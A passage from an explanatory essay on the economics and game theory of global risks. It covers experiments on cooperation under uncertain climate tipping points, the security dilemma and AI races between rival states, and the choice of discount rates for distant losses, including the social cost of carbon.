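| **100 to 200** | 100 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to succeed still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a range ten chips wider, no group reached even the bottom of the range. The average tipping point was 150 in every version, so the uncertainty alone changed the players' behaviour. The results fit the predicted cutoff at a width of 15.8 but do not confirm it exactly, because no group played with a width between 10 and 20.

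The cutoff depends on the payoffs as well as the science. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, cooperation should survive a range of up to 31.6 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg mention evidence that the polar ice sheets tipped in the past at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. To tell whether that range is too wide for cooperation, a negotiator would also need estimates of X and of the cost of deep cuts.

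### Early warnings

Scientists hope to detect signs of an approaching tipping point, such as a system that recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. A reliable warning would narrow the range of where the tipping point might lie, but only after countries had acted for years under greater uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) examines whether cooperation could recover after such a late warning.

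Their 240 participants, from the campus of the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and contributed $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds, seeing what everyone else had contributed. Players in a group that missed the tipping point lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. After round five, some of the groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Ten groups played each version:

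| | Amount needed | Mean group contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known tipping point** | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| **Uncertain, no warning** | $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| **Broad warning** | $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| **Precise warning** | $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant with so few groups. Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten reached the $132 needed to be safe, although this required just $22 from each player.

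Uncertainty reduced cooperation less here than in the Magdeburg experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that self-interested players facing the $0 to $240 range would contribute about $11 per group, while the best total for the group was about $107. The groups contributed $101 on average. Most of the drop from $119 therefore reflects a lower target that made sense for the group, rather than free riding. Players may be better able to sustain cooperation when they can watch each other for ten rounds than when they choose only once.

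In 2026 the same researchers studied a warning that also brings bad news. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online and placed them in groups of five, each player with 40 tokens and the same ten rounds. Some groups began with a tipping point between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. This resembles countries that aim for 2°C and discover that the danger begins nearer to 1.5°C. With 25 groups in each version, these were the shares that contributed at least 150 tokens:

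| Tokens needed | Groups reaching 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| **150 from the start** | 64% |
| **100 to 200 from the start** | 28% |
| **50 to 150, then 135 to 165** | 28% |
| **50 to 150, then 145 to 155** | 36% |

Neither warning helped groups reach 150 tokens significantly more often than groups that faced the higher uncertain range from the start. This is partly because a group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, and one that had contributed 60 by the halfway point needed 90 of those to reach 150. But all 25 groups that received the precise warning contributed at least 100 tokens, compared with 80 per cent of groups that faced the original range throughout. A late warning may thus help countries stay below the limit they first expected, but not below the stricter one.

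Knowing the tipping point is not enough, however, if avoiding catastrophe is very expensive. Every group reached a tipping point known to be 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent reached one known to be 150, which required three-quarters of everyone's money. Also, groups facing a range of 50 to 150 did not contribute significantly less than groups that knew the tipping point was 100. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that the range was too narrow to have the usual effect.

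Learning where a tipping point lies also has a cost. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled players who can buy this knowledge before deciding whether to contribute. It is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, because it can only prompt a useful contribution or prevent a wasted one. Information made groups in the model succeed more often when it was cheap but less often when it was expensive. When buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation emerged at lower levels of risk.

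### From the laboratory to negotiations

All these experiments gave players far better information than negotiators have. Every player received the same information and had the same amount of money. The instructions stated the cost of each contribution, the loss from catastrophe or at least its range, and the range of possible tipping points, each equally likely. Governments have to estimate the costs, the losses and the probability of each tipping point, and they can disagree about every estimate.

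*On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested how uncertainty about the tipping point affects groups of six in the ten-round game. In one version, players knew that the tipping point lay between €0 and €240 but not how likely each value was. It was set by drawing from 52 balls, which a student unaware of the experiment's purpose had distributed among 13 possible values. All groups avoided catastrophe when they knew the tipping point. They were generally less successful when they knew only the probabilities, and least successful when they didn't know those either. Groups coped better with uncertainty when members made early, credible commitments. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some other studies found no significant difference between known and unknown probabilities.

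The experiments suggest that uncertainty about a tipping point tends to make cooperation harder, especially when players choose only once. They cannot show how precisely climate science would have to locate a tipping point for countries to cooperate, because the level of uncertainty at which cooperation fails depends on payoffs that the experimenters chose.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues include the spread of AI among the problems that have this structure. Developers might lose control of AI above some level of capability, but nobody knows what that level is. A developer that goes slightly past an agreed limit would then add only a little to the danger, as a country does by emitting slightly more. But emissions add up across countries, whereas a single advanced system might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe. This difference could be important, and none of these experiments tested a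 game in which one player can cross the tipping point alone.

### An uncertain tipping point compared with none

People may still cooperate more when a tipping point is uncertain than when they believe there is none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, added a version of the Magdeburg game with no catastrophe, in which chips only reduced gradual warming. Self-interested players should contribute nothing in that game, or when the tipping point could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. But groups contributed 49 chips on average with no tipping point, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one. All the differences were statistically significant.

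The prospect of catastrophe raised contributions by more than half, mainly because a quarter of the players now gave some of their expensive chips. This didn't prevent the catastrophe because the risk began to fall only after the hundredth chip. If a real tipping point could be close to current emissions, the same extra effort would lower the risk.

Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel between their game with an uncertain tipping point and climate talks, where countries pledge less than their shared target requires. But players also fell short when there was no tipping point. They proposed 116 chips on average, pledged about 106 and contributed 49. Broken or inadequate pledges are therefore poor evidence that uncertainty about a tipping point holds countries back.

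## Whose payoffs count and what rivals know of them

Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments knew each other's payoffs, but a government deciding whether to arm has to infer its rival's payoffs from weapons, speeches and past behaviour, and the rival may have reason to mislead it.

### How weapons change the payoffs of arming

Jervis traced the payoffs of arming to two features of military technology. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to take the other side's territory or to hold one's own. The second is whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those it would need to attack.

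Suppose two states each decide whether to build a large army, at a cost of 2. If only one builds, it can attack the other, and the attack is more likely to succeed the greater the advantage of offence. If both build, neither can conquer the other. Each is fairly content with what it has, so it values the territory it could take at 4 and the territory it could lose at 20. The payoffs depend on the chance that an attack succeeds:

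| | 5% | 30% | 80% | 80%, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither arms** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Arming alone** | −1.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| **Both arm** | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Holding back alone** | −1 | −6 | −16 | −9 |

When the chance is 5 per cent, each state holds back regardless of what the other does. The game becomes a stag hunt when the chance passes 10 per cent and a prisoner's dilemma when it passes 50 per cent.

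In the last column, states can recognise offensive weapons while a rival is still building them. Half the time, the threatened state finishes its own army before the attack. A state no longer gains by arming when its rival holds back, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Even so, a state does better by holding back only if it is about 95 per cent confident that the other will too.

States that can buy purely defensive weapons, such as fortifications, can make themselves safer without threatening their neighbours. Jervis thought a clear difference between offensive and defensive weapons "comes close to abolishing" the security dilemma. His nuclear example was the submarine-launched missile of the 1970s, which could destroy a city in retaliation but could not find and sink the other side's submarines. Land-based missiles could also destroy the other side's missiles on the ground,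 so each new one gave the rival a reason to build more.

Leaders have often misjudged whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914, most expected attackers to win quickly, as Bismarck's armies had, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that cheap anti-tank missiles had given the advantage back to defenders. Later analyses cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgment. In the example above, a government that believes an attack would succeed 80 per cent of the time will act on the third column even if the true figure is 5 per cent.

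Experts disagree in the same way about AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Karl Mueller replies in effect that a state might attack anyway if it feared its rival was close to gaining this ability. On Jervis's other variable, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that military and civilian AI often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell the two apart. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

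### When a rival might be an aggressor

So far, each state has known that the other is content with what it has. A game has incomplete information when a player doesn't know another player's payoffs. Game theorists usually model this by supposing that the rival is one of several types and giving each type a probability.

Take the version in which an attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The rival may be a security seeker, with the payoffs in the table, or an aggressor that values its neighbour's territory at 20 instead of 4. An aggressor gets 4 from arming alone, so it arms whatever it expects the other side to do. Let *r* be the probability that the rival is an aggressor, and suppose that a security seeker would hold back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of −6r, and arming has −0.8(1 − r) − 2r. Holding back is better only if

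**r < 0.8 / 4.8 ≈ 17%**

A state arms if it sees more than a one in six chance of facing an aggressor, even though it would prefer that no state armed.

The rival faces the same problem. If each state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor, it should hold back only if it is at least 93 per cent confident that the other, if a security seeker, would also hold back. Two security seekers can arm against each other simply because each doubts that the other trusts it.

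Each may then draw the wrong conclusion from the other's weapons. A state may initially see a 10 per cent chance that its rival is an aggressor. If it assumes that security seekers never arm, seeing the rival arm will make it certain that it faces an aggressor. If it thinks half of all security seekers would have armed in the rival's position, the probability rises only to 18 per cent. Jervis found the first assumption in a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) describes a similar problem over Taiwan, where the United States and China both think the status quo is under stress and each blames the other.

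The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust on such models, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and a state cooperates when this belief is strong enough. A security seeker can build trust with a gesture that an aggressor would lose too much by imitating. In the example, a security seeker gains 2 if such a gesture turns mutual arming into mutual restraint. An aggressor that fooled its rival into holding back would gain 6, because it would get 4 instead of −2. The gesture must therefore lower a security seeker's payoff by less than 2 and an aggressor's by more than 6. Scrapping the weapons needed for an invasion might meet this condition, because only an aggressor has much use for them, but giving away money would not, because both types would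 lose the same amount. Kydd interpreted Mikhail Gorbachev's arms cuts in the late 1980s as signals of this kind.

Scholars disagree about whether states can usually find such a gesture. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes one camp that thinks states must assume the worst about each other and another that thinks peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that is convincing but not too risky. It notes that there has been little empirical work on the question. The example suggests that the answer again depends on payoffs. If offence has a large advantage, scrapping weapons is dangerous for a security seeker too, and it may stand to lose as much as an aggressive state would.

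### Incentives to mislead

States could avoid much of this trouble if they could tell each other their payoffs and be believed. In a 1995 article, Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, summarises his three answers: states may be unable to commit to a settlement, the stakes may be indivisible, or states may have private information they have an incentive to misrepresent. That information can include a state's resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the losses of war.

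Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A 20. It would cost B either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. B can expect 40 from war if its cost is low and 20 if its cost is high, so these are the smallest shares it would accept. A has two sensible offers:

| A's offer to B | A's payoff if B's cost is low | A's payoff if B's cost is high |
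|---|---|---|
| **40** | 60 | 60 |
| **20** | 30 (war) | 80 |

A does better with the lower offer if it is more than 60 per cent confident that war would cost B 30. If A makes that offer and is wrong, they fight. Offering 40 would have left A much better off and B no worse off. A resolute B would like to reveal its low cost of war, but an irresolute B would make the same claim to get 40 instead of 20, so A learns nothing from hearing it.

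A state that wants cooperation has the opposite incentive. Jervis advised such a state to understate what it would gain by exploiting its rival and to exaggerate what it would lose if cooperation broke down. But a rival that believes these claims may demand concessions because it thinks the state has little choice but to cooperate. So an outsider who hears a government describe a war or an arms race as disastrous can't easily tell which game the government is playing.

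In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). He hoped that the United States would give up the race. Instead it built faster, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev told President Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not launch a successful attack, so that Kennedy would see no need to strike first.

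Statements about AI are open to the same suspicion. A government might exaggerate the risk of catastrophe to persuade its rival to slow down, or understate it to show that it won't be frightened out of the race.

### How politicians ranked the outcomes of an arms race

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Plous (1985) tried to measure the payoffs of the nuclear arms race by surveying US senators and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite. He also reviewed American and Soviet political declarations. He concluded that the two sides might be in a "perceptual dilemma", in which they disagree about the payoff matrix and neither has it right.

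Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defined the idea more exactly. Each side likes mutual arms reductions best and wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms. But each believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed. These rankings fit the definition, with 4 for the best outcome:

| | A side's own ranking | The ranking it attributes to its rival |
|---|---|---|
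| **Both reduce arms** | 4 | 3 |
| **Arming alone** | 3 | 4 |
| **Both arm** | 2 | 2 |
| **Reducing arms alone** | 1 | 1 |

The left column is a stag hunt and the right column is a prisoner's dilemma. A side that believes the right column is correct expects its rival to arm whatever it does, so it arms too. Both sides then behave as they would in a real prisoner's dilemma.

In a perceptual dilemma, however, one side can correct the other's false belief by disarming a little first, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the other side would take advantage. In a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested this in an experiment that compared a strategy of matching the other player's moves with one that cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched. The cooperative opening increased cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma.

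The surveys are weaker evidence about what the superpowers wanted. A senator has good reason to tell a researcher that America prefers mutual disarmament, whatever the senator privately thinks. The Soviet answers came from stand-ins. For the 1993 paper, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders, so their answers show how outsiders saw the rivalry. Other Australian respondents, from parliament, business, the army and peace groups, more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma. Plous thought that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

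The surveys make it plausible that rivals can misjudge each other's payoffs for years, but later researchers have done little to establish how often this happens. Kause and colleagues (2026) mapped research on what people believe and feel about nuclear weapons and found mostly scattered, one-off studies.

### Information about rivals in technology races

Better information about a rival does not always make a race safer. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. Each unit of safety lowers its performance in the race by one unit. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

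The effect of information depends on how decisive a small lead is. If two states learn that they are far apart in capability, the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when luck matters a lot, the first effect is stronger, so states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the result reverses once a performance lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning. States that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

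If the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public, the leader wins and chooses a level of safety equal to its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is then:

| Lead in capability | η = 0.2 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 50% | 80% | 89% |
| **0.4** | 0% | 20% | 56% |

Enmity matters as much as the size of the lead but is harder to observe. A spy can count computer chips more easily than measure how much a government would hate its rival to win. In the basic model both states know η, so the model covers uncertainty about what a rival can do but not about what the rival wants. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses a related model, also makes the outcome depend on hostility. A laggard that is only moderately adversarial waits until it has caught up with the leader before using a risky technology.

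These results bear on a dispute among the contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period when nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage expects fierce competition to cause accidents, misuse or conflict, and thinks speed itself leads companies and states to neglect safety. If a small lead in AI is decisive, transparency could worsen the neglect that worries Brundage. If luck matters more, Kreps has a stronger case for transparency, though not necessarily for speed.

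### Interests within a state

Most models of the AI race, including Root's, treat a country as a single player. But a country's leaders, parties and agencies may want different things. After the Napoleonic Wars, liberal and conservative statesmen saw different domestic dangers in war. According to Jervis, liberals feared that large armies would lead to despotism, while conservatives feared that wars would lead to revolution.

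Sometimes an analyst can represent a faction by changing one number. In the first table of this section, an army costs 2, and with a 30 per cent chance of a successful attack the game is a stag hunt. Suppose the government depends on regions that make weapons, and the contracts offset so much of the army's cost that its leaders count it as only 0.5. Arming alone is then worth 0.7 to them, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst who used the cost to taxpayers would wrongly predict that an assurance from the rival could prevent the arms race.

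In other cases, no set of numbers can represent the state. Suppose three parts of a government, with equal votes, rank the possible outcomes of an AI race:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign ministry** | Treaty with inspections | Informal restraint | Race |
| **Intelligence agency** | Informal restraint | Race | Treaty with inspections |
| **Armed forces** | Race | Treaty with inspections | Informal restraint |

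The government prefers the treaty to informal restraint, informal restraint to a race, and a race to the treaty, each by two votes to one. Payoffs cannot represent these preferences, because each outcome would need a higher number than the next, and the last a higher number than the first. What the government does will depend on who sets the agenda. Groups within the government may also disagree about the facts. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders in the same government can understand the same uncertainty differently.

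### The cost of a disaster to a firm

The choice of player has its largest effect on the cost of catastrophe. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion could gain $20 billion by releasing a system before it has finished testing. A disaster would destroy the company and cost the world $50 trillion, a quarter of it in the company's home country. The added risk at which an early release stops being worthwhile depends on whose losses count:

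| Whose losses count | Loss from the disaster | Cutoff for the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| **The company's shareholders** | $0.5 trillion | 4% |
| **Its home country** | $12.5 trillion | 0.16% |
| **The whole world** | $50 trillion | 0.04% |

If an early release adds 1 per cent to the risk, the expected cost is $5 billion for the shareholders and $500 billion for the world. The company releases the system because it gains more than $5 billion, although the world's expected loss is 25 times the company's gain. An analyst needs the shareholders' figure to predict what the company will do, and the world's figure to judge whether the release is good for the world.

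Courts could narrow the gap by making the company pay for the damage, but they can't collect more than it owns. The gap is also narrower for disasters that would kill the company's own executives and shareholders, who presumably care about more than lost profits. It is probably widest for disasters that are terrible for others but that the company's decision-makers expect to survive.

A government that counts only its own citizens' losses also ignores most of the world's losses. *The IAEA Solution* starts from the problem that those who deploy a new technology often keep the benefits but spread the risks widely. It examines pacts in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact changes the laggard's payoffs without requiring it to care about anyone else.

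Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. Each state then has even less incentive to be careful, because its own care protects it less. If the winner and the loser contribute equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's care mattered, provided that it was not already choosing complete safety.

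### Inferring payoffs from behaviour

Economists can address many of these difficulties by inferring payoffs from players' actions instead of their statements, as they do when estimating the value of a statistical life. States do this too. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons.

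Chamberlain's inference was sound because Germany had more weapons than a security seeker would need. When security seekers and aggressors would buy the same weapons, a purchase reveals little about which type a state is. States in a perceptual dilemma also behave like states in a prisoner's dilemma, so even a complete record of their arms purchases might not show which game they were in.

Even when a choice reveals something, it usually reveals a combination of beliefs and values. In the LessWrong post's model of the AI race, a side that would build superintelligence even if its rival held back must think the probability of catastrophe is below its cutoff. It may think catastrophe is unlikely, or it may have a high cutoff because it values victory highly compared with avoiding catastrophe. An observer who sees only the decision to build can't tell which explanation is right.

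An observer who expects conditions to stay the same can predict that the side will build again without knowing why it built before. But suppose new research convinces everyone that the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent. A side that counts catastrophe as three times as bad as victory is good has a cutoff of 25 per cent and would still build alone. One that counts it as eight times as bad has a cutoff of 11 per cent and would stop, although both would have built at 10 per cent.

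With ordinary goods, people experience the results of their choices and adjust, so their later choices are better evidence of what they value. No government has experienced a nuclear war between great powers or the loss of control over a superintelligent system, so governments' past choices reflect how bad they imagined these outcomes would be. They might have chosen differently had they known what the outcomes were like.

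## Choosing a discount rate for distant losses

A government that knew exactly how bad a catastrophe would be would still have to decide how much weight to give it if it were a century away. Small differences in the yearly discount rate compound into very large differences in that weight:

| Yearly discount rate | Present value of a loss of 100 in a century |
|---|---|
| **1.4%** | 25 |
| **2%** | 14 |
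| **3%** | 5 |
| **5.5%** | 0.5 |
| **7%** | 0.1 |

If preventing the loss cost 10 today, a government would pay at a discount rate of 2 per cent but not at 3 per cent.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually think about the discount rate with a formula that Frank Ramsey developed in 1928. The formula includes two reasons to value an extra dollar less if it comes later. One is pure time preference, written δ, which gives future welfare less weight only because it comes later. The other is that people may be richer by then, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

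The symbol η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much welfare from an extra dollar. If η is 2, they get a quarter as much. The weight on an extra dollar in year *t*, compared with a dollar today, is therefore

**e^(−δt) × (Cₜ / C₀)^(−η)**

where C is consumption per person. If consumption grows at a steady rate *g*, then Cₜ / C₀ equals e^(gt), and the weight becomes e^(−(δ + ηg)t). The discount rate *r* is the yearly rate at which this weight falls:

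**r = δ + ηg**

With δ at 1 per cent, η at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the discount rate is 3 per cent. After a century of such growth, people are about seven times as rich, so an extra dollar adds about one-seventh as much to their welfare. Pure time preference multiplies that by a little over a third, which gives the 5 per cent in the table above.

### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate economics for the British government. He and Nordhaus both used the Ramsey rule, with different numbers:

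| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure time preference (δ)** | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| **Loss of value with wealth (η)** | 1 | 2 |
| **Growth (g)** | 1.3% | 2% |
| **Discount rate (r)** | 1.4% | 5.5% |

Nordhaus's rate falls as growth slows, and *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives his long-term figure as 4.5 per cent. Stern called for deep emissions cuts at once, while Nordhaus recommended modest cuts that would become steeper over the century. When Nordhaus used discounting close to Stern's in his own model, the model's near-term carbon tax rose about tenfold, so most of their disagreement came from the discount rate.

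Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person's suffering should count as much in 2100 as it does today. His 0.1 per cent allows only for the chance that humanity will not survive.

Nordhaus started from the returns that people earn on capital. If investments yield 5.5 per cent a year, 25 invested today grows to more than 5,000 in a century. A government that spends the 25 on preventing a loss of 100 a century from now leaves future people poorer than if it had invested the money.

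The argument for discounting at the market rate of return works only if somebody invests the money and passes the proceeds to the people who suffer the loss. No government can bind its successors to preserve such a fund for a century. Market returns also reflect how living people trade off their own consumption over time, and people not yet born take no part in those trades. The argument is weakest for catastrophes, because the fund cannot compensate the dead and might itself be destroyed.

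The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that Stern's numbers have an awkward implication too. In a simple model where capital earns 4 per cent and technology does not improve, they imply that society should save 97.5 per cent of its income for later generations. Raising η to 2 lowers this to 49 per cent but also raises Stern's discount rate from 1.4 to 2.7 per cent.

The ethical case against pure time preference therefore does not settle the discount rate. Someone who rejects it entirely but cares a great deal about inequality might set η at 2. With growth of 2 per cent, this gives a rate of 4 per cent, because sacrifices today would then transfer money from poorer people to richer ones.

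### What economists and philosophers recommend

Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists in a 2001 survey what interest rate to use for climate policy. Their answers ranged from −3 to 27 per cent, with a median of 3, but he did not ask for their reasons. Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting, and asked them about each part of the Ramsey rule as well as the overall rate. Recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 and a mean of 2.3. More than three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

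The respondents agreed less about the reasons. The most common answer for pure time preference was 0, but the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean 1.1 per cent. Most wanted both ethics and market returns to inform the rate, with more weight on ethics. Many recommended an overall rate different from the one their own values of δ, η and *g* would give, often because they wanted to allow for uncertainty or for natural goods becoming scarcer.

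*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) found that philosophers also favour a discount rate of 2 per cent. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, only 29 philosophers took part, so their support is weaker evidence than the economists'.

This agreement narrows the dispute less than it seems to. Between 1 and 3 per cent, the present value of a loss of 100 a century from now still ranges from 37 to 5. Experts who agree on 2 per cent today may also disagree if growth changes. When growth is 2 per cent, an expert who sets δ at 0 and η at 1 recommends a rate of 2 per cent, and so does one who sets δ at 1 per cent and η at 0.5. If growth doubled, the first would recommend 4 per cent and the second 3 per cent. If consumption instead shrank by 1 per cent a year,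 the first would recommend −1 per cent and the second 0.5 per cent.

### Why uncertainty about the rate makes it decline

A government that cannot decide between two discount rates might use their average. Weitzman showed in 1998 that it should average the present values instead, which gives a different answer. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, and stays the same for ever:

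| Years until a loss of 100 | Present value at 1% | Present value at 5% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 90.5 | 61.4 | 76.0 | 2.8% |
| **50** | 60.8 | 8.7 | 34.8 | 2.1% |
| **100** | 37.0 | 0.8 | 18.9 | 1.7% |
| **200** | 13.7 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 1.4% |

The effective rate starts near 3 per cent and falls towards 1 per cent as losses become more distant. At 5 per cent, a distant loss has almost no present value, so nearly all of the average present value comes from the 1 per cent case. A government that used 3 per cent throughout would value the loss in 200 years at 0.3 instead of 6.8.

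The French economist Christian Gollier noticed that the same reasoning seems to work in reverse. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1 per cent and $131.50 at 5 per cent. The average is $67.10, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3 per cent, and this rate rises the longer the money is invested. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. Their explanation was that the large gains at 5 per cent go to people who are already rich, so they add less to welfare. Once the calculation allows for this, both methods give the same rate, which declines over time towards the lowest possible value.

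The effective rate declines only if the uncertainty is persistent. If the rate were drawn at random each year, as either 1 or 5 per cent, years with high and low rates would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay near 3 per cent for ever.

### How far the rate moves the social cost of carbon

The developers of GIVE, the model that adds up the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, ran it with four near-term rates. An earlier example had two blocs of countries that could each cut a tonne for $100 and that each bore half of the harm. The discount rate alone determines which game they play:

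| Near-term discount rate | Social cost of carbon | Game between the two blocs |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5%** | $308 | Each cuts whatever the other does |
| **2%** | $185 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **2.5%** | $118 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **3%** | $80 | Both are better off if neither cuts |

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, used this sensitivity to argue that governments should not use models of the social cost of carbon in regulation. Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025), in *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model*, argued for a rate of 7 per cent, the real return on the New York Stock Exchange over two centuries. With a fixed rate of 5 per cent, the social cost of carbon for 2020 was only $28. They concluded that officials can get whatever figure they want by choosing the assumptions.

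Resources for the Future, a research institute that helped to build GIVE, replied that Heritage's own results mostly support a high figure. In those results, the social cost of carbon was $119 at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent and $109 when the model ignored the last 150 of its 300 years. Raising the discount rate brought it below $50 only at 5 per cent or more. The institute defended 2 per cent as the long-run average real yield on US Treasury bonds. It also objected that refusing to use an uncertain estimate amounts to using an estimate of exactly $0.

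Resources for the Future has the better argument about zero, since a range from $28 to $308 gives no reason to choose a number outside it. Heritage is right that the rate matters a great deal. For a tonne emitted in 2030, Frei and colleagues report GIVE estimates of $350, $219 and $145 at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 per cent. *Social Cost of Carbon* (Gae and Dayaratna, 2025) reports $387, $233 and $140 from a second model, DSCIM, at the same rates. The two models differ by no more than 11 per cent at each rate, but raising the rate by half a percentage point cuts either estimate by 34 to 40 per cent.

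A return of 7 per cent on shares includes a reward for risk, because shares tend to lose value when people can least afford it. The same rate is right for emissions cuts only if they too bring most of their benefits in good times. This may be true of cuts that prevent ordinary climate damage, which grows with the size of the economy. But cuts that prevent a catastrophe bring their benefits when people would otherwise be poor, as insurance does, and this justifies a rate below that of safe bonds.

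The method of discounting can matter as much as the rate. GIVE normally applies a higher rate in simulated futures where the economy grows faster, as the Ramsey rule requires. When Frei and colleagues applied a fixed 2 per cent to every future, the social cost of carbon for 2020 rose to $697. A few futures with very rapid growth have enormous damages in dollars, and a fixed rate does not discount these more heavily to reflect how rich the people suffering them would be.

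### Guidance in the United States

From 2003 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, told agencies to analyse new rules using discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate approximated the return on safe government bonds, and the higher rate approximated the return on private capital. In November 2023 the office replaced both with 2 per cent, largely because market interest rates had fallen. For distant effects it also adopted declining rates, which according to the National Law Review fell from 2 per cent for effects up to 2079 to 1.1 per cent for effects in the 2160s.

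The 2023 revision lasted just over a year. President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), issued on 31 January, directed the Office of Management and Budget to restore the 2003 guidance, which it did in February. In April, the office's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 version of its guidance on federal programmes. Agencies therefore again use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent for regulations. A loss of 100 a century away, worth at least 14 under the 2023 guidance, is now worth 5 at the lower rate and 0.1 at the higher.

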